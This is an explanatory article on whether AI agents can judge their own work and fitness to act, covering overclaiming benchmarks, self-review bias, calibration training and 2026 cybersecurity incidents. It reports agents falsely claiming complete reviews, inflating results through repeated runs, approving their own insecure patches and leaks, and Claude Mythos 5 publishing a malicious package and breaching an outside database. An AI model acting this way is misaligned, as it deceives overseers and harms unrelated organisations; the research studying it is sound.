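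Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so the false claims didn't come just from losing track of the last few files. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 looked at only one of 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full.

These rates don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

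### No need to infer intent

When Claude Opus 5 reviewed the payments service, it reported reading all 221 files, "not a sample", but its transcript contained lines from only 175. It may have lost track, confused listing a file with reading it, or learned in training that such sentences earn approval. The claim is false whichever explanation is right, and the evidence against it was already in the agent's context, so the test can identify it as false without knowing what the agent intended.

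The test doesn't depend on the quality of the review either. An agent that falsely claims to have read every file is overclaiming even if it finds every defect, but missing every defect doesn't count as overclaiming if the agent admits that it skipped half of the files.

Cases where agents didn't mention that their reviews were incomplete are less clear-cut. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had touched only 136 of them. Calling this misleading requires a judgment about what a reader would assume. The omission is hard to excuse because the prompt had asked how the agent scoped its review, but a cautious reader could rely on the figure for explicit false claims, which appeared in 52.8% of incomplete reviews.

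An AI model made these judgements, so Smyth and colleagues ran it eight times on each incomplete review. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were over whether a report had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap. This shows that the model was consistent, but it could still have made the same mistake every time.

An agent's intent can remain unclear even when its transcript looks damning. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a technique for training language models. Both agents struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs, which let a useless method look better by chance. If a method's scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten repeats will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average.

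Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. The transcripts show that both agents recognised the repeats would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, since they could exclude the inflated scores without deciding.

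### What the false claims concealed

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file.

Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not, so unread material probably explains most of the difference, and the claim itself did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8% of defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hard to find. But their users knew that someone still had to check the remaining material. In another proof review, Claude Opus 5 told its user that 113 unread proofs were the main gap in its report.

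Reading everything doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Smyth and colleagues also gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to sign the proof off. When it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in corrected form without noting the change, and said that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written. If so, the model made a false claim about its checking because it mistakenly believed the proof was sound.

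### Sharing the work among agents

An agent may skip files because reading them all is tedious, so Smyth and colleagues tested whether sharing the work would help. In 1,200 more runs, they gave six Claude and GPT models the same five tasks. They required the agent to delegate parts of the review to subagents (copies of a model that the main agent directs) in half of the runs and prohibited delegation in the other half.

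| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46% | 31% |

Smyth and colleagues emphasise that incomplete reviews became more misleading with delegation. The last row may matter more to a user, since delegation reduced the total number of misleading reports by about a third. The incomplete reviews in the two columns also come from different sets of runs, because delegation completed many reviews that would otherwise have had gaps.

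But if a delegated review is incomplete, the agent probably hasn't disclosed the gap. The main agent may have no information about it, because it receives what its subagents report and not necessarily everything they read. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### Preferring one's own work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that judges its first draft better than an expert's has little reason to revise it or ask for help.

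Epoch itself decided which work was better, and there were few tasks. The previous month's round used 11, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The preference also has several possible causes. In that earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer made a simple one. A model that prefers the cluttered chart might recognise it as its own, or might like clutter no matter who made it.

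Researchers were studying this preference before agents were common. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and they linked this ability to its preference for that writing. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity. They found that models give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, which usually includes their own output. In 2025, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models also favour text from related models.

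Some of this preference may be justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. Chen and colleagues studied this in 2025 using questions with verifiable answers, and found that self-preference causes a disproportionate share of judging errors when the model's own answer is wrong. Even so, when an experiment compares different texts, it is hard to tell whether a model prefers its own text because it wrote it or because of what the text contains.

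### The same action in a different place

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoided this problem by keeping the work the same and changing where it appeared. The software around a language model labels each part of a conversation as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. The researchers had a model write a patch for a real software bug and then obtained ratings of the patch in three ways:

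- in a new conversation, where the user supplied the patch;
- in a follow-up question, where the patch appeared as the assistant's previous reply;
- in the same reply in which the model wrote the patch.

In the new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 for the follow-up question and 0.89 for the single reply. The share of pairs in which the model rated a broken patch above a working one thus rose from about 1% to 11%. Ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. An overseer could have compensated for an equal rise by raising the approval threshold, but not for this one.

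The 0.99 is surprisingly high, since the separate reviewers in Kaddour's experiment did little better than chance on a harder set of bugs. The bugs in Khullar's experiment come from a well-known public collection, so the models may have seen the fixes in training. The drop between conditions is therefore more informative than the starting level.

The bias also affected judgements of safety. Khullar and colleagues hid comments in software projects telling the model to write insecure code, and kept the patches in which it complied. In one set-up, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction, with the higher rating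 given to its own action, were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings. When the user supplied the patch and described it as the model's own, another model's or nobody's in particular, the model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Telling a model to treat its own work as a stranger's would therefore probably not remove the bias. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it answered made no consistent difference either.

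Developers can easily miss this problem. When the patches came from a different model, the AUROC was 0.99 in all three formats. A developer who tests a reviewer on stored examples may therefore expect 0.99 and get about 0.9 once the reviewer judges its own work. Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 in short exchanges, so their results do not show how large the bias is in newer models or in sessions with hundreds of steps.

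### Familiar style, blind spots and rewards

An agent might approve its own faulty work because it favors familiar text, because it doesn't know enough to see the fault, or because training has rewarded it for work that looks finished. Khullar's experiments distinguish some of these explanations, since each predicts leniency in different cases.

| | Own patch, as the assistant's reply | Own patch, supplied by the user | Another model's patch, as the assistant's reply |
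|---|---|---|---|
| If familiar style were the whole cause | Lenient | Lenient | Strict |
| If a blind spot were the whole cause | Lenient | Lenient | Depends on the fault |
| If the follow-up format were the whole cause | Lenient | Strict | Lenient |
| Usual result in the coding tests | Lenient | Strict | Strict |

Models usually graded leniently only when they had written the text themselves and it appeared as the assistant's reply. This result shows that stylistic preference can't be the whole explanation. Khullar and colleagues go further and conclude that it can't explain the effect, but a model may still need to recognise familiar text before it treats a reply as something it has committed itself to. The pattern also had exceptions, such as a set of computer tasks involving scams and malware, where ratings shifted even though the model had not generated the actions.

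When a model catches the fault in a new conversation, a blind spot can't explain the bias, because the model evidently knows enough to see the fault. Blind spots can explain many other failures, though. All three models in Kaddour's experiment, for example, made the same wrong prediction on most tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D render by GPT-5.5. To expose it, a judge would have to open the project and inspect the geometry, and an AI judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do that. Starting a new conversation wouldn't help, and neither would switching to a different model that was equally bad with the software.

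Smyth and colleagues suggest that rewards may explain false claims of completion. A grader who sees only the final report may prefer "I reviewed everything" to "I skipped 46 files", and training would then penalise disclosure. Lovén and colleagues model a similar reward for approval, but in their model it inflates a forecast rather than a description of past work. A related possibility is that training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it.

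OpenAI has blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading. The reward explanation could still be right, because the training may have taught models to admit that a task is impossible without teaching them to admit that they skipped part of a possible one.

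Smyth and colleagues did not test what causes the false claims. One direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models on long reviews, grading one on its report alone and the other on its report and transcript. If rewards for appearing finished are the cause, the second model should make fewer false claims even when it reads no more files.

### When self-review helps

In 2024, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve, and sometimes did worse. A review can do harm because it also gives the model a chance to spoil correct answers. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and its review fixes a share f of wrong answers but spoils a share b of right ones. The review raises accuracy only if

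(1 − p)f > pb.

If a review fixes 20% of wrong answers (f) and spoils 5% of correct ones (b), a model that starts with 80 correct answers out of 100 fixes four and spoils four. If a better model starts with 95, it fixes one and spoils nearly five. A stronger model therefore needs a more reliable review to gain anything from it.

Part of the difficulty is again that the work is the model's own. In 2025, Tsui and colleagues described a "self-correction blind spot", in which models fixed errors from outside sources but left identical errors in their own output. The models could recognise the errors, so the failure is closer to Khullar's result than to a lack of knowledge.

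Khullar and colleagues suggest copying the action and the transcript into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. This takes somewhat more computation than asking a follow-up question, which can reuse the processing of the earlier conversation. It also removes only the leniency that comes from authorship. The reviewers in Kaddour's experiment were separate copies and were still badly overconfident.

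Self-review is more likely to work when the agent can get new evidence, for example by running tests. Failed tests can expose wrong answers that the agent would have approved on a second reading, which raises f, and passed tests can keep it from changing right answers, which lowers b. Consistent with this, running code in the tool experiments by Xuan and colleagues made a small model modestly less confident in its wrong answers. Going back to the source can also help. In one OverclaimBench run on the payments service, Claude Fable 5 had six subagents read all the code line by line, then checked every serious finding against the source again and reported all four planted defects.

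The agent still has to interpret the new evidence correctly. The empty answers in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment were a clear sign of a faulty set-up, but Astra treated them as a discovery. The agent also has to report the evidence. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had plenty of feedback from their training runs, but anyone relying on their write-ups would probably not have learned that the improvements came from repeating the runs.

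## Experiments: what models know about their own ability, and whether training improves it

A model can predict its own success without knowing anything special about itself. If a bug report is vague and the bug involves a dozen files, an outsider who has never seen the model work could guess that the model will probably fail. Researchers who study metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own mental states, therefore look for information about a model's competence that the model has and an outsider lacks. If models have no such information, an overseer could lose little by replacing the agent's self-assessment with a prediction from an outsider, who would have no reward at stake.

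### Two games that need no confidence figure

A model's stated confidence is poor evidence of self-knowledge, because models have learned from human writing how confident and unconfident people talk. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed an approach from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a trial they expect to fail.

In the Delegate Game, a model and a teammate try to get as many questions right as they can together. For each question, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate. It has already seen how often the teammate got earlier questions right. Ackerman also tested the model alone on the same questions to find out which ones it could answer. A model with some sense of its own knowledge should answer those itself and pass more of the others to the teammate.

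A model could also do this by passing on questions that would look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore measured the link between ability and choice after removing the effect of surface clues, such as the topic, the length of the question and human ratings of its difficulty. Many of the 17 models still kept more of the questions they could answer, and this tendency was generally stronger in newer models. But the largest partial correlation on any of the four sets of questions was 0.3, which means that ability accounted for at most about 9% of the variation in choices that the surface clues left unexplained.

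This measure may understate the models' self-knowledge, since it also depends on how good their internal signal is. When Ackerman replaced correctness with how evenly a model spread its probability over the answer options, the best model's partial correlation rose to nearly 0.5. The models seem to use a signal of this kind, but it is a weak guide to correctness. The probability a model gave to its chosen answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75.

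Some models also almost never delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were biased towards answering in nearly every condition. An agent with the same habit would fail to ask for help even when its doubts were informative.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have answered. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told, truthfully or not, that its previous answer was wrong. To succeed, it must identify the answer it would have given and choose a different one. Because models' answers vary anyway, Ackerman also ran a version in which the model was told only that its response had been lost in transmission. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 40% after being told it was wrong, it scores 25%, because the share of changed answers rose by 20 points out of a possible 80.

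Recent models had modest success at anticipating their answers. Some may have used other strategies, but none of the alternatives Ackerman tested could explain the GPT models' results. The models that did well were not the ones that did well in the Delegate Game, so anticipating an answer seems to be a different skill from judging whether it is right.

### Tests of introspection

In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first's behaviour from a record of its outputs. The first model was more accurate, which suggests it used information the record did not contain. But models struggled when the prediction required reasoning over a long output, such as a story, and the training did not help with related tasks. That is discouraging for agents, which work through long sequences of steps.

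A model's ability to predict its answers is also different from its ability to tell whether they are true. A model may correctly predict that it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia without detecting that this answer is wrong.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal state more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether models could judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, and found that models could appear to introspect without meeting this standard. For example, a model can infer that its temperature is high from the strange text it has just produced, but anyone reading the text can make the same inference.

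Other researchers change a model's internal state and test whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern for a known concept to a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could sometimes detect and name the concept, though Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied in its answers that anyone had injected a concept, even though its internal layers carried clear signs of detecting it. These signs faded near the output. Adding accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model could also partly identify the concept, since its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about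 which of nine concepts it was, about a third of the 3.17 bits needed to identify it every time.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that claims of introspection may be premature. In their tests, models could not reliably tell whether someone had tampered with their internal state or with the text they were reading. A model might therefore pass an injection test by noticing that something is odd, without recognizing that the cause is internal. They also re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels based on their own hidden states, and found that classifiers with access only to the input did just as well.

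Shiller repeated injection experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) and described a year of results as "fairly messy". Shiller found that other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. Whether models can introspect remains an open question, partly because the most plausible candidates are proprietary models that outside researchers can't directly examine.

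These findings have little direct bearing on fitness to act. An agent could detect an injected concept perfectly and still not recognize that it is about to fail a task. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' result suggests that a model can contain information that its answers contradict, which gives some reason to hope that training could improve self-assessment.

### Predicting one's own mistakes and another model's

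It is more useful for an overseer to know whether a model can predict its own correct answers better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to make such predictions, using records of which questions each had answered correctly on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When the models saw only the question, Llama correctly predicted whether it would answer correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted whether Llama would do so 78.2% of the time.

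These two figures are weak evidence by themselves. Llama answered about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always said "yes" would have scored about the same. A more informative result came when the predictors could also see the answer. Qwen was then better than Llama at predicting whether either model's answers were correct, including Llama's own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers. A model that is weak in a subject therefore gives more wrong answers and is also worse at recognising them.

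Records of past performance predicted a model's correctness better than its self-knowledge did. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models. On average, it predicted each model's correctness better than a version trained on that model's record alone, with an AUROC 0.041 higher. On MMLU, it also predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B, a much larger model, better than Llama3-70B's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. The skill carried over well to models outside the training data but less well to new sets of questions.

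Self-assessment can still be useful when it is no better than an outside prediction, because the agent may be the only judge available. But the result fits Variengien's suggestion that models retain little about the hard tasks they solved in training, which would mean they lack the record that makes predictions good.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

One way to supply the record is to train the model on it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that were rewarded. A typical reward is one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

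In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to the usual reward. If a model states confidence q, and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it receives

Y − (q − Y)².

With a true chance of success p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right, p. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

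Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The choice of score matters too. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier penalty, a model with a 20% chance of success would average 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Under Damani's reward, it would average 0.04 for the honest attempt, so answering wrongly on purpose would lower its reward.

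Nothing here depends on whether the model's confidence passes a gate, so the reward gives the model no incentive to inflate it. But someone must still supply Y, because a model can't train itself to be calibrated using only its own opinion of which answers are correct.

### Training an agent on final outcomes

Damani's reward applies to a single answer, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, extends the idea to whole tasks:

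1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At every step, it chooses an action and states its confidence that this attempt will eventually succeed.
2. Each attempt ends in success or failure, and this outcome becomes the label for all of its steps.
3. Each step earns a Brier reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is the label.
4. The training compares each attempt's outcome and each step's reward with the averages for the six attempts, and makes better-than-average outputs more likely.

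Suppose two of the six attempts succeed. A confidence of 90% scores 0.99 on a successful attempt and 0.19 on a failed one, for an average of 0.46. If nothing yet distinguishes the attempts, the best confidence to report is 33%, which scores 0.78 on average. Labeling the attempts takes no extra work, because this kind of reinforcement learning already runs several attempts at each task and records which ones succeed.

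Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Four agents received different versions of the calibration reward. A control agent received a reward only for writing its confidence in the right format.

| | Untrained | Format reward only | Four calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64–0.70 |
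| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success rate for the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |

The drop in calibration error is limited evidence of better self-assessment, because lowering confidence at every step would also have reduced the error. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, while the untrained agent's average confidence was 48%. Training lowered that average to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 6% at every step would have had an ECE close to zero, but its confidence could not have been used to separate tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. The rise in AUROC is smaller, but it shows that the agents also got better at giving higher confidence to steps from successful attempts than to steps from failed ones.

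Small additions to the reward can also bias the reports. One version included a bonus of 0.4c(1 − c) to keep the confidence c away from 0% and 100%. This moves the best report from p to (p + 0.2)/1.4, for example from 5.7% to about 18%. The agent trained with it ended with an ECE of 0.115, while two agents with a different bonus ended at about 0.054.

The agents' confidence was least reliable at the top of the scale. Among the most confident 10% of steps, higher confidence did not consistently mean a higher success rate, and across all steps the agents were overconfident in the highest confidence band. A gate that allows dangerous actions only at high confidence would depend on this part of the scale.

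### Which tasks, and which attempts

A forecaster who knows only each task's chance of success can still get a fairly high AUROC. This forecaster can't tell a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task, so they have task-level foresight but no attempt-level foresight.

Task-level foresight helps a team decide which work to give an agent, as Devin's ratings of issues before work starts are meant to do. Stopping an agent that has just taken a wrong turn requires attempt-level foresight, because the agent may usually complete that task, and a task-level forecast would still predict success.

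Hathidara separated the two by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. On ALFWorld, AUROC in this comparison was 0.61 over the first three steps before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. None of the four agents met Hathidara's preset criterion. Each agent had only 15 to 20 tasks with both successes and failures, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain.

The agents learned to recognise difficult tasks sooner. In a separate check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent gave its confidence as exactly 50% at the first step every time, and in the main test it began to distinguish harder tasks from easier ones well only after receiving some feedback. After training, it could make part of that judgement at the first step. When all six attempts at a task fail, the training lowers confidence at every step, including the first, so the agent learns that the task is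 difficult without learning what made any particular attempt go wrong.

A second experiment, on a set of text-based games called TextWorld, showed some attempt-level foresight. Training raised the same-task AUROC by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, though the first-step estimate is imprecise (0.11 to 0.43). All attempts begin with the same view of the game, so the first-step gain must come from judging the first action. There was no improvement over the whole episode.

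Tests also need a simple baseline, because a long attempt is usually a failing one. In an earlier stage of the work, Hathidara trained agents on recorded attempts, and their confidence scored AUROCs of 0.68 on ALFWorld, 0.72 on TextWorld and 0.85 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. The trained confidence did contain some information beyond those two measures, but an overseer who looked only at its AUROC would have overestimated the agent's ability to predict its own success.

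### When confidence tracks consistency

Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment, so these results don't show what happens when a trained agent meets an unfamiliar kind of task. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied this with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model to predict, before answering, how much probability it would give to the correct option. They then tested each model on topics left out of that training.

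Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. The comparison is slightly unfair because the trained figure came from an added component that read the model's internal state, not from a written answer. But the improvement held for every model and every set of questions.

Yax and colleagues then checked whether the models had learned to predict accuracy or something that usually goes with it. They measured output consistency, which is

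1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

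On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones covered new topics such as ophthalmology.

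Tests across subject areas support this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on new arithmetic questions, but on science and medicine questions their confidence followed their consistency. The less a question resembled the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can read its own consistency on any question but has to learn its accuracy from results, much as an outside observer would. They cite a 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they see also follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

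An agent might be trained on its results at many companies where a database called "staging" was always a test copy. If "staging" is the live database at a new company, the agent would still identify it as a test copy every time it was asked, so a confidence score based on the consistency of its answers would be high. The training would have improved the agent's average calibration but left it certain that a destructive command on the live database was safe.

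Asking a model the same question repeatedly wouldn't reliably reveal such errors either. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions, then generated three more answers to each. One model made nine errors, and in four of those cases all three extra answers agreed with the wrong one. The same happened with two of the other model's eight errors.

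But stated confidence can carry information that agreement between answers doesn't. In the same experiment, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. These figures are imprecise because there were so few errors. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning also changed 4% to 9% of the decisions at an 80% threshold.

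Consistency can also underestimate accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares training targets for Qwen3-14B's confidence. One target was how often the model gave each answer across repeated attempts, and another was the estimate of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. On about 13% of questions, the probe's estimate was much higher than the answer frequency. The frequency underestimated accuracy on these questions by 38 percentage points, while the probe's estimate was close to the actual accuracy. Training the model to state the probe's estimate also corrected many of its originally overconfident reports. So a model's internal state can be a better guide to its accuracy than either its reports or its consistency, at least on questions like those used to train the probe.

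Other work confirms that calibration training helps on unfamiliar material but leaves a larger error there. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), fine-tuning for calibration reduced ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar benchmarks and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones, with confidence averaged over several answers. The fine-tuned models were therefore about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as models without fine-tuning were on familiar ones.

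### Rewarding a separate honest report

Calibration training improves forecasts, but agents also make false claims about finished work, such as having read every file. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a method to address such claims, called confessions. After the model answers, they ask it whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. During training, they reward the confession only for honesty, and this does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it.

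Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or exploiting a flawed test. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as on how honest it was. It would mean that the model confessed to 89% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, but to only 56% if it misbehaved in 10%. The model often confessed honestly even before this training, which improved its honesty only modestly.

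Rewarding a model for honest confessions works only if telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward. A grader may reward a false confession if it is convincing. A confession also comes after the work, too late to prevent harm. And a model can confess only to failures it has recognised, so an agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy would have nothing to report. Confession is more promising when an agent has left files unread, because the evidence is already in its context.

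### The strongest current models

Most of these training experiments used models far weaker than the best current ones. Hathidara also trained a 14-billion-parameter agent, which is still a small model, and found a smaller improvement, with AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.73.

Results from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They estimate that 44% of the findings no longer hold in today's models and that another 34% have weakened. Most of the findings that no longer hold were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, while findings about preferences and judgement tended to last. The tendency of AI judges to prefer their own work has grown stronger. Poor self-knowledge could plausibly persist or fade, though the upward trend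 in Ackerman's games is some reason to expect improvement.

The work on confessions did train one of the strongest models of its time, but for honesty about past behaviour. Developers may have trained newer models to forecast their success on long tasks without publishing the results. The late-2026 models that Yang and colleagues tested in a simulated house were fairly good at ranking their chances of success but were still generally overconfident, so whatever training they had received had not removed this overconfidence.

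Stronger agents may also be harder to train this way, because they fail less often. If an agent succeeds half the time, 97% of groups of six attempts will contain both a success and a failure. If it succeeds 95% of the time, only about 26% will, and the other groups provide almost no information about what distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. Developers can choose harder tasks to get more failures, but those tasks may differ from the ones the agent will face in use. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that the agent's confidence would then reflect more how consistently it chooses an action than whether the action is right.

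## Incidents and field data: systems that misjudged whether to act

Most experiments on self-assessment test whether an agent can tell that it will fail a task or has already failed. In several incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, the agents were capable enough but misjudged their permission or their situation, and they acted against organisations unrelated to the task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents involving four Claude models and seven test runs. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a fictional organisation's system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The operators' prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected. The prompts also didn't say which systems were in scope, so Claude had to decide for itself whether the systems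 it reached were part of the exercise.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that it appeared to be on the real internet and that publishing the package there would be wrong. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation and never seriously reconsidered.

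Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out on July 30, before the company had found the fourth incident. It treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation because it had relied on Claude's statements about its own beliefs. By then the company's researchers had tested those statements in several other ways.

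### Whether the evidence was clear

Mythos 5 might have made an honest mistake if the signs had been ambiguous. To check, the researchers showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly interpreted the results that way after only 1% of its actions. It described them as part of the simulation after 72% and didn't address the question after the other 27%.

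The comparison is slightly unfair to the original run. The copies had to answer a direct question, while Mythos 5 was only thinking aloud. The copies also saw each result without the earlier context, in which the operators had said there was no internet access, and an agent has some reason to trust its operators on that.

A second test avoids both problems. The researchers paused the original transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400. The model became more certain that nothing was real even as the evidence against this grew.

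Its answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the facts. When the researchers presented the question as a private note that no operator would read, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13%. When it admitted some chance of harm, they asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

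In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. It also argued that its next step, registering an account, would do no harm in itself. But 5% was already too high for the plan as a whole. The formula for when to act justifies a plan with a 5% chance of hitting a real organisation only if the loss would be less than 19 times the gain, which here was progress in an exercise.

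### Whether the belief mattered

If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it thought the internet was simulated, then evidence that it was real should have changed its behaviour. The researchers tested this by editing the transcript just before the model committed to its plan and rerunning it from there. When they added signs of a real system, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

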